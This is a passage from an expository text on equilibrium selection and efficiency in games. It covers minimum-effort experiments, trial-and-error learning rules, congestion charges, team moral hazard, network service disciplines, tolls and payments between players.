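A potential function predicts this difference. For $n$ players it is $\min_j e_j-c\sum_j e_j$, which equals $(1-nc)e$ when everyone chooses $e$. The potential is therefore highest at the best equilibrium if $c$ is below $1/n$ and at the worst if $c$ is above $1/n$. Van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs correspond to $c=0.5$, which is the threshold for two players, so the potential is highest at the worst equilibrium in any group of three or more.

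Experimenters have found other ways to raise effort:

- **Higher rewards.** In groups of four that had settled on low effort, Jordi Brandts and David Cooper increased the reward for a higher minimum. Effort rose, with large increases working no better than small ones, and it mostly stayed high after they cut the reward again.
- **Slow growth.** Roberto Weber started with pairs that coordinated well and added members gradually. Some of the resulting large groups kept effort high, provided that newcomers had seen how the group behaved before they joined.
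- **Messages.** Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann let players announce what they intended to choose. The announcements were not binding, but groups that could make them often reached the best equilibrium.

So coordination failure is not inevitable, but an efficient equilibrium does not attract people merely because it is efficient.

### Why a learning rule must respond to payoff levels

In many models of learning, players respond only to what they could gain by switching. In logit learning, for example, players revise their choices one at a time and usually, but not always, pick the action with the highest payoff. In a game with a potential function, they eventually spend most of their time at the outcome with the greatest potential, which in the minimum-effort experiment is the worst equilibrium.

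Players who respond only to their gains from switching cannot reliably find efficient equilibria. The first section's prisoner's dilemma and its altered version have the same gains from switching, so these players will behave identically in both, even though mutual defection is efficient only in the altered version.

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) finds that such dynamics do rule out some inefficient equilibria in which players randomise. An equilibrium in which every player plays every action with positive probability is weakly Pareto-optimal among nearby profiles if it meets the paper's stability condition. This holds after removing the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the others' choices. The paper notes that learning can still settle on inefficient pure equilibria.

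### Pradelski and Young's rule

Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, designed a learning rule that uses payoff levels. Players see only their own payoffs and need not know they are in a game. Each player remembers a benchmark action, the payoff it expects from that action, and one of four moods. The number $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, sets the rate of experimentation.

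1. **Content.** The player usually repeats its benchmark action, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it tries another at random. If this pays $\Delta$ more than the benchmark payoff, the player adopts it with probability $\varepsilon^{G(\Delta)}$. Otherwise it goes back.
2. **Watchful or hopeful.** If a content player's payoff changes when it has not experimented, someone else must have caused the change. The player becomes watchful after a fall and hopeful after a rise, and repeats its benchmark action. A second low payoff makes a watchful player discontent. A second high payoff makes a hopeful player content, with the higher payoff as its new benchmark. If the payoff returns to normal, so does the player.
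3. **Discontent.** The player picks an action at random every round. If it gets payoff $u$, it settles on that action with probability $\varepsilon^{F(u)}$ and becomes content.

For example, a commuter who is content with their usual route occasionally tries a new one. If the usual route gets slower for two days running, the commuter starts trying routes at random and is more likely to settle on a fast one than a slow one.

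The functions $F$ and $G$ are linear and decreasing, so higher payoffs and larger gains are more likely to be accepted. With $n$ players, $F$ must lie between 0 and $1/(2n)$, and $G$ between 0 and $1/2$. The game must also be interdependent, which means that at any profile, any group that doesn't include every player can change the payoff of at least one player outside it.

Pradelski and Young prove that if such a game has a pure equilibrium, the stochastically stable states are the pure equilibria with the highest welfare. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the players spend almost all their time in those equilibria, though they still leave occasionally because they never stop experimenting. If the game has no pure equilibrium, the rule favors profiles in which welfare is high and players would gain little by deviating.

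To see why this works, consider how often the players settle on a profile and how long they stay there. When everyone is discontent, the chance that they all settle on a profile with payoffs $u_1,\dots,u_n$ is of order

$$\varepsilon^{F(u_1)+\dots+F(u_n)} .$$

Since $F$ is linear and decreasing, this is largest for the profile with the highest welfare. Upsetting an equilibrium requires at least two experiments close together, so players stay there for on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds. At any other profile, a single successful experiment is enough, so they stay for on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(1+G)}$ rounds, where $G$ is evaluated at the largest available gain.

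The share of time players spend at a profile is proportional to the chance of settling there times the length of stay. The sum of the $F$ values is below $1/2$, so for an equilibrium this product is larger than $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$. For any other profile it is smaller, because $G$ is also below $1/2$. Players therefore spend more time at an equilibrium than at a profile that is not one. Stays at all equilibria are of the same order, so among them players spend the most time at the one they settle on most often.

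### Where the guarantee fails

The minimum-effort game is not interdependent. If everyone chooses 1, no group that leaves someone out can change that person's payoff, because the outsider's effort of 1 is still the minimum. Play can leave this equilibrium only if all $n$ players experiment in the same round, which has probability of order $\varepsilon^n$. But one player who tries a low effort twice in a row can upset any better equilibrium. With three or more players, Pradelski and Young's rule therefore spends almost all its time at the worst equilibrium, much as the students did. The capacity game has a similar weakest-link structure and can also violate interdependence.

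Congestion games often satisfy the interdependence condition, which requires that any group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside the group. Pradelski and Young note that if drivers can choose any route, any group of them can switch to a road that someone else is using and slow that person down.

Even when the theorem applies, the selected equilibrium may not be strongly Pareto-optimal. Pradelski and Young call an equilibrium efficient if no other equilibrium dominates it, so a profile that is not an equilibrium may still dominate it. The rule can even select a dominated equilibrium when a strongly Pareto-optimal one exists. For example, we can add a third action to the first section's prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If both players choose the new action, the row player gets 4 and the column player gets −3.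 If only one does, both get −4.

This game has two pure equilibria, mutual defection and the profile where both players choose the new action. Mutual defection has a welfare of 2, but mutual cooperation dominates it. The other equilibrium has a welfare of 1, but it is strongly Pareto-optimal because the row player gets 4 in no other profile. The rule selects mutual defection because its welfare is higher. The rule is certain to select a strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium only if no dominated equilibrium has the highest welfare among the equilibria. This holds, for instance, if some equilibrium maximises welfare over all profiles.

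### Maximising welfare without requiring equilibrium

In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) drop the requirement that the outcome be an equilibrium. They had in mind systems such as wind farms, where each turbine affects the wind that reaches the others in ways engineers do not fully understand.

Under the learning rule, each player is either content or discontent, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A content player experiments with probability $\varepsilon^c$, where $c$ is greater than the number of players. If its action or payoff differs from its benchmark, even because someone else experimented, it accepts the new action and payoff with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, where $u$ is the new payoff, and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent player tries actions at random and accepts each with a probability given by the same formula.

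A single experiment can now upset any profile, so players stay at equilibria no longer than they stay elsewhere. Only the chance of settling on a profile matters, and for a profile with welfare $W$ it is of order $\varepsilon^{n-W}$. Marden and colleagues prove that in interdependent games, the stochastically stable states are exactly those in which everyone is content at a profile of maximal welfare. By the weighted-sum argument, such a profile is strongly Pareto-optimal.

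They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets $1/2$ if both cooperate and $1/3$ if both defect, while a lone defector gets $2/3$ and the other player gets 0. To compare the two rules, let $F(u)=0.2(1-u)$ and $G(\Delta)=0.45-0.6\Delta$ in Pradelski and Young's rule. The table leaves out constant factors.

| | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
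| **Pradelski and Young: chance of settling** | $\varepsilon^{0.20}$ | $\varepsilon^{0.27}$ | $\varepsilon^{0.27}$ |
| **Pradelski and Young: rounds per stay** | $\varepsilon^{-1.35}$ | $\varepsilon^{-1.25}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| **Marden and colleagues: chance of settling** | $\varepsilon^{1}$ | $\varepsilon^{1.33}$ | $\varepsilon^{1.33}$ |
| **Marden and colleagues: rounds per stay** | $\varepsilon^{-c}$ | $\varepsilon^{-c}$ | $\varepsilon^{-c}$ |

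With $\varepsilon=0.001$, players who follow Pradelski and Young's rule spend roughly 55 times as long in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation. Under Marden and colleagues' rule, they spend roughly ten times as long in mutual cooperation as in mutual defection.

Marden and colleagues' rule is better suited to machines that a designer controls than to rivals, because a player who ignores the rule can exploit one who follows it. Suppose player 1 keeps defecting while player 2 follows the rule. If player 2 settles on defecting, player 1 can cooperate for one round, which changes player 2's payoff and usually makes it search again. After around $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, player 2 will by chance settle on cooperating, with a payoff of 0, and stay there for around $\varepsilon^{-c}$ rounds, while player 1 gets $2/3$ instead of $1/2$.

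### How long it takes

The main objection to these rules is that they are slow, and Pradelski and Young's own example shows how slow. Two players each choose A or B. Each gets 40 if both choose A and 50 if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 30 and the other gets 10. Both matching profiles are equilibria. A is safer because its average payoff against a player who is equally likely to choose either action is 35, compared with 30 for B. Many other learning models therefore select A.

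Pradelski and Young use $F(u)=0.1-0.001u$, so the chance of settling is of order $\varepsilon^{0.12}$ for the equilibrium at A and $\varepsilon^{0.10}$ for the one at B. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the players spend about $\varepsilon^{-0.02}$ times as long at B as at A. For this ratio to reach 10, $\varepsilon$ would have to be $10^{-50}$, and a typical stay at either equilibrium would last about $10^{100}$ rounds. If $F$ is as steep as the conditions allow, a ratio of 10 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-8}$, and a typical stay lasts about $10^{16}$ rounds.

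Changing $F$ and $G$ cannot remove the problem altogether. Pradelski and Young cite Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour's result that, when players do not know one another's payoffs, the number of rounds they need to reach an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. They also cite a similar result by Yakov Babichenko for reaching Pareto-efficient outcomes.

They reply that the theorem describes what happens as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and that players who experiment more often might reach an approximate equilibrium quickly in some games. They leave this as an open problem.

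Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, speed up learning in a special case. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a content player who gets 1 stops experimenting because it cannot do better. If some profile gives everyone 1, players in an interdependent game eventually reach such a profile and stay there forever, even if $\varepsilon$ is not small. In the example above, dividing all payoffs by 50 gives both players 1 at B. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, players leave A after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}=400$ rounds but never leave B. However, the players have to know the highest possible payoff, and users of a congested resource can seldom all get their best outcome at once. If no profile gives everyone 1, the guarantee is essentially the same as Pradelski and Young's.

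Taupin and colleagues also adapt the rule to noisy payoffs, since a player could mistake noise for a change in others' actions. Each player repeats an action for a number of rounds proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, averages its payoffs, rounds the average down to a multiple of $\delta$, and ignores changes of a single $\delta$. The players still do not communicate, and the long-run outcome is approximately the same as without noise, except that the rule cannot distinguish profiles with nearly equal welfare. A smaller $\delta$ lets the rule detect smaller differences in welfare but requires longer averaging.

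### One-bit signals

Players who can communicate can search for good equilibria in a more organised way. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025) uses one-bit signals from each player to find outcomes with high welfare. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, extend the method to finding equilibria and to stochastic games, where players' actions also affect the situation they face next. Each player observes the current situation and its own rewards, but not the other players' actions or rewards.

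In an ordinary repeated game, the method works as follows:

1. In each phase, every player picks an action at random and mostly sticks to it, occasionally trying others to estimate what they would pay.
2. If another action would pay more than the chosen one by over some tolerance, the player signals "discontent".
3. Otherwise it signals "content" with a probability that rises with its payoff.
4. Each player counts how often it used each of its actions in phases when everyone signalled "content". After a fixed number of phases, it commits to the action with the highest count.

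The probabilities in the third step are chosen to multiply to $\xi^{C-W}$, where $W$ is the welfare of the profile, $C$ is a constant at least as large as any possible welfare, and $\xi$ is between 0 and 1. The players are therefore most likely to all be content at the approximate equilibrium with the highest welfare. Welfare can be the sum of the payoffs or, for a more equal outcome, the sum of their logarithms.

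The tolerance determines the result in the prisoner's dilemma of Marden and colleagues. A player gains $1/6$ by defecting from mutual cooperation. If the tolerance is below $1/6$, both players can signal "content" only when both defect, but at $1/6$ they can also do so when both cooperate. At that tolerance, with $\xi=0.01$ and $C=2$, both signal "content" in 1% of the phases in which they cooperate and 0.2% of those in which they defect, so they will probably commit to cooperating.

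Kiremitci and colleagues measure regret, the total welfare that players lose by not playing the best approximate equilibrium from the start. They prove that under mild conditions expected regret grows at most logarithmically with time, apart from a term due to experimentation. This is much more informative than a result about vanishing $\varepsilon$. But the players must still find good profiles by chance. With the previous section's 50 drivers and two roads, any given profile comes up about once in $10^{15}$ phases. Hart and Mansour's bound is on how much information players must exchange, so one more bit per player per round cannot avoid exponential time in the worst case.

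Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, address a different limitation, the requirement that every signal reach every player. Players in an ordinary repeated game observe only their own payoffs and can send messages only to their current neighbors, over links that may fail. Each message is a table of who signalled what in the last $m$ phases, with blanks for signals the sender does not know. A player combines its neighbors' tables, discards entries on which they disagree, and takes a majority vote over several phases to decide whether everyone was content.

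With $n$ players, $m=n-1$ is enough for every signal to reach everyone if the network stays connected. In a row of five players, for example, a signal takes four phases to get from one end to the other. Kiremitci and Sayin prove a regret bound of the same form as before. They also simulated random networks with failing links, measuring welfare by the sum of payoffs and by their product. They report that players could still select good equilibria.

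Methods designed for one kind of game can be much faster than trial and error. The iterated algorithm for the capacity game, for instance, needs at most one round per link because it uses knowledge of how the game works.

### Learning that favors the worst-off player

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies players who form beliefs about one another. Each player observes the current situation and some signal of what the others do, which may be noisy or just its own payoff. It chooses a nearly optimal response to its beliefs and tests those beliefs against what it has observed. It replaces beliefs that fail. It also occasionally replaces beliefs that pass, with a probability that falls as its expected payoff rises. The players send no messages.

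The player with the lowest payoff is the most likely to change its beliefs and disrupt the current outcome. Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable states are therefore approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest payoff of any player. If players differ in how their payoffs affect exploration, these states maximize the lowest transformed payoff instead, which can favor some players over others. Like the earlier theorems about stochastic stability, this one applies in the limit as random exploration vanishes, so the objection about speed remains.

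Maximising the lowest payoff does not ensure strong Pareto-optimality, even among equilibria. If one equilibrium gives two players 1 each and another gives them 1 and 5, the lowest payoff is the same in both, although the second dominates the first.

Wang and Wu apply their result to competing firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. In the earlier resource game, two firms each earn $1/9$ in the one-round equilibrium but could each earn $1/8$ by producing less. Repeated play lets them sustain the higher profit in equilibrium by producing more after signs that a rival has cheated. Wang and Wu prove that if firms are patient enough, remember enough and monitor one another accurately enough, suitable learning parameters lead every firm to earn more than in the one-round equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their combined profit can come arbitrarily close to a monopoly's. The firms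 need not aim for joint profit or agree to collude, but customers still pay more because the firms produce less.

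## Changing the sharing rule or adding payments

When a game has no efficient equilibrium, a designer may be able to change the payoffs. In the resource game where user $i$ earns $x_i(1-X)$, two users each take $1/3$ and earn $1/9$, but each would earn $1/8$ if both took $1/4$. Suppose the designer charges $1/4$ per unit. User $i$ then earns $x_i(3/4-X)$, and each user takes $1/4$ in equilibrium. Total use is $1/2$, which maximises joint earnings before the charge. Whether the users benefit depends on where the money goes:

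| | Use per user | Payoff per user |
|---|---|---|
| **No charge** | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| **The money leaves the group** | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| **Each user's charge goes to the other** | 1/4 | 1/8 |

If the money leaves the group, the users are worse off than with no charge, and the outcome still isn't Pareto-optimal for them, because each would earn about 0.070 instead of 0.0625 if both cut back to $3/16$. The outcome is strongly Pareto-optimal only if we count whoever receives the money as a third party.

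If each user's charge goes to the other, user 1 earns

$$x_1(1-X)-\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac14x_2 .$$

User 1 cannot affect the last term, so both users still take $1/4$. Their payoffs now add up to $X(1-X)$, which is at its maximum, so the equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal.

With $n$ users and a charge of $p$ per unit, each user stops where $1-p-X-x_i=0$ and so takes $(1-p)/(n+1)$. Setting this equal to the efficient amount, $1/(2n)$, gives

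$$p=\frac{n-1}{2n}.$$

This charge equals the harm that one more unit of use does to the other users. Together they take $(n-1)/(2n)$ units, and they lose 1 on each of those units for every extra unit used. With ten users, the charge is 0.45. If the designer splits the revenue equally among all $n$ users, each gets back $1/n$ of what it pays, so the charge must rise to $1/2$, however many users there are.

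The equilibrium is efficient even though payoffs are smooth and no user's choice is at an endpoint. This is consistent with Dubey's theorem because the payments exactly cancel the users' first-order effects on each other. A slightly wrong charge would make the equilibrium inefficient again, but charging 0.24 instead of 0.25 would reduce two users' joint earnings by only about 0.02%.

### Compensating players who would lose

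When players differ, the profile with the highest total payoff may leave some of them worse off. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, study payments between players that sum to zero. These payments don't change the total payoff, so the profile that maximises it remains strongly Pareto-optimal. The designer must make this profile an equilibrium and then add fixed amounts to compensate anyone who would lose.

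In one of their examples, two players choose any real numbers and receive

$$f_1=-(x_1-4)^2-x_2^2+2x_1x_2,\qquad f_2=-(x_2-4)^2-2x_1x_2 .$$

The equilibrium is $(4,0)$, with payoffs of 0 and −16. The total payoff is highest at $(4,2)$, where the payoffs are 12 and −20, so player 2 would lose 4 by moving there. If player 1 pays player 2 $4x_1+4x_2-16$, then $(4,2)$ becomes an equilibrium, because the payment discourages player 1 from raising $x_1$ and encourages player 2 to raise $x_2$. Player 1 pays 8 at $(4,2)$, which leaves payoffs of 4 and −12, so each player gains 4 compared with the original equilibrium.

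A designer may prefer some other profile, for instance to favor one player, but with two players the first-order argument limits the options. At an equilibrium, each player's choice affects the total, to first order, only through the other player's payoff, so the equilibrium is inefficient unless at least one player's choice has no first-order effect on the total.

With three or more players, a designer can set payments so that a change that helps one player hurts another. Yan and colleagues prove that, under smoothness and concavity conditions, the designer can then make any profile a strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium without leaving anyone worse off, as long as the profile's total payoff is at least as high as the original equilibrium's.

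This result is limited because the original equilibrium also meets that condition. Suitable payments could make it strongly Pareto-optimal without changing anyone's choice or payoff, by ensuring that every joint change would cost somebody money. An outcome can therefore be Pareto-optimal under a payment rule and still be wasteful.

Yan and colleagues also find that favouring a player can backfire. Suppose the designer in the example maximises a weighted average of the payoffs before payments. If player 2's weight is above about 71%, the best permitted profile has the same total as the original equilibrium, so there is no gain to share and player 2 still gets −16. If the designer instead maximised the unweighted total and gave player 2 the whole gain, player 2 would get −8.

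### When only the total is visible

The charges above require the designer to see what each user takes. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies the case where only joint output is visible. Member $i$ of a team chooses an effort $a_i$ at a cost of $v_i(a_i)$, and the team produces $x(a)$. A sharing rule pays member $i$ an amount $s_i(x)$ that depends only on output, and the payments add up to $x$.

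No differentiable rule of this kind makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium, assuming that every member's efficient effort is positive. The proof is short:

1. Efficiency requires that a little more effort costs each member as much as it adds to output, so $\partial x/\partial a_i=v_i'(a_i)$.
2. In equilibrium, extra effort must cost each member as much as it adds to that member's pay, so $s_i'(x)\,\partial x/\partial a_i=v_i'(a_i)$.
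3. Together these require $s_i'(x)=1$ for every member, so the slopes add up to $n$.
4. The payments add up to output, so their slopes must add up to 1. This is impossible if the team has more than one member.

For example, suppose two workers with efforts $a_1$ and $a_2$ produce $a_1+a_2$, and worker $i$ has an effort cost of $a_i^2/2$. If they split the output equally, each chooses an effort of $1/2$ and gets $3/8$. If both chose an effort of 1, each would get $1/2$.

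Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this proof leaves open whether a rule with jumps or kinks could work, and gives a full proof that none does. Suppose output falls by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Any member could be responsible, so each must lose enough pay to make causing the fall not worthwhile. Near the efficient efforts, a member who causes it saves about $\varepsilon$ in effort. Total pay would therefore have to fall by about $n\varepsilon$, but it falls by only $\varepsilon$ because the members share all the output.

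The same problem arises in the resource game if payments can depend only on total use. To make the efficient amounts an equilibrium, the payment to every user would have to fall by $(n-1)/(2n)$ for each extra unit of total use, so the payments could not always add up to zero. If the designer sees individual use and there are two users, an extra unit used by user 1 can cost user 1 a quarter and earn user 2 a quarter, so the payments balance.

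A team can also solve the problem by sometimes withholding output from the workers. In the example, each worker could receive 1 if output is at least 2 and nothing otherwise. An effort of 1 each is then an equilibrium, and it is strongly Pareto-optimal because it maximizes total surplus and the workers receive the whole output. But it is also an equilibrium for neither to work, since one worker alone would have to spend 2 on effort to earn 1.

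The threat must also be credible. If output were 1.9, the workers would rather share it than lose it, so someone outside the team has to take it. Holmstrom concludes that this gives firms with a separate owner an advantage over partnerships that divide their output among the members.

### Users who share a network switch

In *Making Greed Work in Networks* (1995), Shenker considers a designer who cannot use money but can choose the order in which a network switch serves its users. User $i$ sends packets at random times at an average rate of $r_i$, and the switch can process one packet per unit of time on average. User $i$'s queue $c_i$ is the average number of its packets at the switch. Each user prefers a higher rate and a shorter queue.

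If the switch never idles while packets are waiting, the total queue depends only on the total rate $R$:

$$\sum_i c_i=f(r)=\frac{R}{1-R}.$$

The service discipline, the rule for choosing which packet to serve next, determines how the users share this total. Under first-come-first-served, each user's queue is proportional to its rate. Suppose two users each have a rate of $1/4$. If one of them sends slightly more, the total queue grows by 4 per unit of extra traffic, but that user's own queue grows by only 3 and the other user's grows by 1. Both users therefore send too much, and Shenker finds that an equilibrium under this discipline is never Pareto-optimal.

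Could another discipline do better? Shenker considers disciplines that treat all users alike, never idle while packets are waiting, and never shorten one user's queue when another sends more. He adds some technical conditions and proves that no discipline in this class makes every equilibrium Pareto-optimal:

1. For the equilibrium to be efficient, each user must bear all the extra queueing that its traffic causes, so $\partial c_i/\partial r_i=\partial f/\partial r_i$.
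2. The switch does not know what users want, and any rates are an equilibrium for some preferences. The condition must therefore hold at all rates, which means that $c_i=f-h_i$, where $h_i$ does not depend on $r_i$.
3. Adding this up over all $N$ users gives $(N-1)f=\sum_i h_i$.
4. With two users, $f$ would have to be a function of one rate plus a function of the other. But a rate of $1/4$ produces a queue of $1/3$ alone, and two such rates produce a queue of 1 instead of $2/3$.

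With more users, differentiating the equation in step 3 once with respect to every rate makes the right side zero but leaves the left side nonzero.

The result depends on the form of $f$. Suppose instead that three users share a money cost of $X^2$ and user 1 pays

$$x_1^2+2x_1(x_2+x_3)-2x_2x_3,$$

with similar formulas for the others. The payments add up to $X^2$, and each user pays the full cost of any increase in its own use. If the users' benefits are concave and depend only on their own use, every equilibrium then maximises their total payoff, and the designer need not know the benefits. However, a user who takes nothing receives money, and a switch cannot give anyone a negative queue.

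### What Fair Share guarantees

Shenker recommends a discipline called Fair Share. With two users, the switch gives top priority to all of the slower user's packets and to an equal amount of the faster user's traffic. The faster user's remaining packets wait until no others are present. With more users there are more priority levels. The table compares the two disciplines when one user's rate is 0.2 and the other's rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

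| Rates | Total queue | First-come-first-served | Fair Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.33 and 1.17 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 and 3.0 | 0.33 and 3.67 |

Under Fair Share, a user's queue is never longer than it would be if everyone sent at that user's rate. The game always has exactly one equilibrium, where nobody would prefer another user's rate and queue to their own. Users reach it by any reasonable method of trial and error, whereas under first-come-first-served their adjustments can grow instead of settling down. Shenker proves that Fair Share is the only discipline in the class with these guarantees.

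If users have identical preferences, the Fair Share equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal. Suppose two users each have a payoff of $4r_i-c_i$. Under Fair Share, each sends at a rate of 0.25 and receives a payoff of 0.50. Under first-come-first-served, each sends at about 0.29 and receives about 0.47. Shenker proves that, for any discipline in the class, an equilibrium can be Pareto-optimal only if all rates are equal, and that Fair Share achieves every such outcome.

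These results use a demanding standard because they compare an equilibrium with every outcome that any discipline could achieve. Suppose the users' payoffs are $2.25r_1-c_1$ and $4r_2-c_2$. Under Fair Share, their rates are $1/6$ and $1/3$. If user 1 sent 0.01 less, the total queue would shrink by about 0.039. User 1 would need 0.0225 of that reduction to make up for its lower rate, leaving about 0.017 for user 2. Both users could therefore gain, but only if a different discipline divided the queue between them.

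Under Fair Share, the equilibrium is always strongly Pareto-optimal if we compare it only with other rates that users could choose. Suppose other rates dominated it, and consider the user with the lowest of those rates. Fair Share never gives a longer queue at that rate than this user has, so the user could have done at least as well by choosing the same rate in equilibrium, and it does not gain. If it does not lose either, then nobody's equilibrium rate is below this rate, and the user's own rate is unchanged because each user has only one best rate. The same argument then applies to the user with the next lowest rate, and so on. First-come-first-served fails even this easier test, because all users would gain if each sent slightly less.

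Shenker notes that the impossibility result can be avoided if users can send the switch extra signals and the switch can deliberately idle while packets are waiting. Some disciplines then make every equilibrium Pareto-optimal. As with Holmstrom's teams, an efficient equilibrium is possible because some of what the players share can be wasted.

### Road tolls

In Braess's network, the new road raises every driver's travel time from 65 to 80 minutes. Suppose the road has a toll that drivers consider equivalent to 25 minutes of travel. If they split evenly between the two old routes, a driver who switched to the new road would save slightly less than 25 minutes, which is not enough to justify the toll. The even split is therefore an equilibrium, and it is strongly Pareto-optimal. Since nobody pays the toll, there is no revenue to return.

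Total driving time is lowest when 500 of the 4,000 drivers use the new road. A toll worth 22.5 minutes achieves this, but each driver's time and toll then add up to 67.5 minutes, which is worse than the even split. If the road authority divides the revenue equally among all drivers, this sum falls to about 64.7 minutes for everyone.

*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) makes a similar point about commuters who queue at a bottleneck. A toll that varies over time can replace the queue, with each traveller paying in money what they used to lose by waiting. Before any refund, travellers are as well off as they were with the queue. The authority can then return the money to them, whereas time spent waiting is lost for good. The example assumes identical travellers. If they differ, an equal refund may not compensate all of them.

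Earlier research established exactly which steady traffic flows can become equilibria under suitable tolls, even if drivers value time and money differently. *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026) studies the same question for flows that change over time. A planner can use such results to identify achievable flows, but an achievable flow need not be Pareto-optimal for the drivers who pay the tolls.

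A road authority may also have to set each road's toll without information about the rest of the network. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, note that even the best such tolls can leave very inefficient equilibria. They prove that in the worst cases, each player is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the outcome with the lowest total cost.

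The earlier game with three players and short and long options illustrates this without tolls. At the inefficient equilibrium, each player is indifferent between staying and switching, so a subsidy of 0.01 for the short option would make one of them switch. The others would then follow, and each player's cost would fall from 5 to about 2. Some dominated equilibria are harder to upset, such as the one in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player strictly prefers to defect.

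### Power control in wireless networks

Phones that share a base station face a similar problem. A phone that transmits with more power gets a clearer signal but interferes with the others. The standard measure of quality is the signal-to-interference ratio, which compares a phone's signal with the interference and noise.

If users care only about this ratio, they don't need a price to reach an efficient equilibrium. Rasti, Sharafat and Seyfe (2009) prove in *Pareto-Efficient and Goal-Driven Power Control in Wireless Networks* that every phone then transmits at full power and that the outcome is Pareto-efficient. Improving one phone's ratio without worsening another's would require every phone to increase its power, which is impossible because each is already at its maximum.

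The outcome can still be very unequal. Suppose the base station receives at most 1 unit of power from a distant phone and 4 from a nearby one, and each phone's ratio is

$$\frac{10\times\text{its own received power}}{\text{the other's received power}+1}.$$

At full power, the ratios are 2 and 20. Rasti and colleagues propose a price proportional to the ratio. If quality is the logarithm of the ratio and the price is $1/5$ per unit, each phone aims for a ratio of 5. Both reach it when the base station receives 1 unit from each. The distant phone is still at full power, so this outcome is also Pareto-efficient in terms of quality. At a price of $1/4$, both phones would end up with a ratio of 4, although both could have 5.

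The price is a way to control the phones' behavior, so it makes sense to judge the result by signal quality without counting the price. In a version without central control, the phones compute their own prices. The price makes the outcome fairer without making it less efficient, but it leaves the nearby phone worse off.

Pricing can improve efficiency when users also care about battery life. *Pricing and power control in a multicell wireless data network* finds that the equilibrium without prices is inefficient and that a price on transmit power improves it. According to Rasti and colleagues, earlier schemes of this kind brought the equilibrium closer to Pareto-efficiency without reaching it.

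### Players who pay each other

Players may be able to arrange payments without a designer. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) let each player promise money to another on condition that the recipient makes an agreed choice. In the prisoner's dilemma from their paper on group deviations, a player gains 0.4 by defecting from mutual cooperation. If each promises the other 0.45 for cooperating, the payoffs become:

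| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| **Defect** | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and the two promises cancel out when both cooperate. Liu and colleagues use promises of 0.4, the smallest amount that works. But at that amount, a player whose partner cooperates is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so there are also dominated equilibria in which one player defects.

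Players must also be willing to make the promises. In this example they are, since a player who withdrew its promise could expect the other to defect. But Liu and colleagues prove that in some two-player games, no set of promises supports the profile with the highest total payoff. A simple example shows why. Player 1 chooses between a risky and a safe project, and player 2 chooses whether to help:

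| | Help | Don't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 5, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **Safe** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

The total is highest if player 1 chooses the risky project and player 2 helps. Player 2 will help only if promised at least 3. But player 1 can get 4 by promising nothing and choosing the safe project, so player 2 would have to promise player 1 at least 2 to choose the risky one. Player 2 would do better to withdraw that promise, help anyway and keep at least 3.

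Liu and colleagues show that a mediator can solve this problem by making a binding offer that covers both payments and choices. Each player must accept or decline the whole offer, and if anyone declines, everyone plays the original game. In any finite game, such an offer can support the profile with the highest total payoff. In the example, the offer could have player 1 choose the risky project and pay 0.5 to player 2 for helping. Their payoffs would be 4.5 and 0.5, compared with 4 and 0 in equilibrium without the offer.
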